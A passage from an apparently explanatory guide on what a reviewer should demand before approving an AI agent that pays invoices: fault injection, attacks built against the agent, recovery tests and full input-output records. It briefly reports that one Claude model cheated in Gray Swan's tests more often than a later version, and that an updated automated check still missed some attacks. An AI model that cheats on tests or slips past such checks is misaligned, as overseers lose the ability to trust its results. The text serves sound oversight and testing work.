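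An agent that writes code would need a different design because it has no equivalent of the supplier register. Its builder would depend more on restricted permissions, tests and review before the code goes into use.

### Evidence for a reviewer to request

A reviewer who has to approve the agent should ask for:

- the written fault assumption, the worst-case loss, and a list of everyone who can change the rules, the register, the voter or the signing keys;
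- fault-injection results for each call, on invoices that the agent should pay and on those it should refuse, with the number of runs;
- the counts behind any claim about replicas, including how often they return the same wrong value and which providers and routers they share;
- results from attacks designed against this particular agent, including some that its builders never saw;
- false alarms, held invoices and staff hours from real use, and the share of planted bad payments that the staff caught;
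- a clear separation of measured error rates from those that someone calculated by assuming independence;
- a recovery test in which the agent crashes just after sending a payment and does not send it again;
- complete records of inputs and outputs for a sample of tasks, so that the reviewer can trace a failure to one call.

The builder should repeat the fault injection, the co-failure test and the attacks after any change to the model, prompts, tools or routers. In Gray Swan's tests, Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5, so results for one version may not hold for the next.

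Improvements can also break something that used to work. After Anthropic strengthened its automated check, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The reviewer should ask for results from the old tests as well as the new ones, with the date and exact model version of each result.
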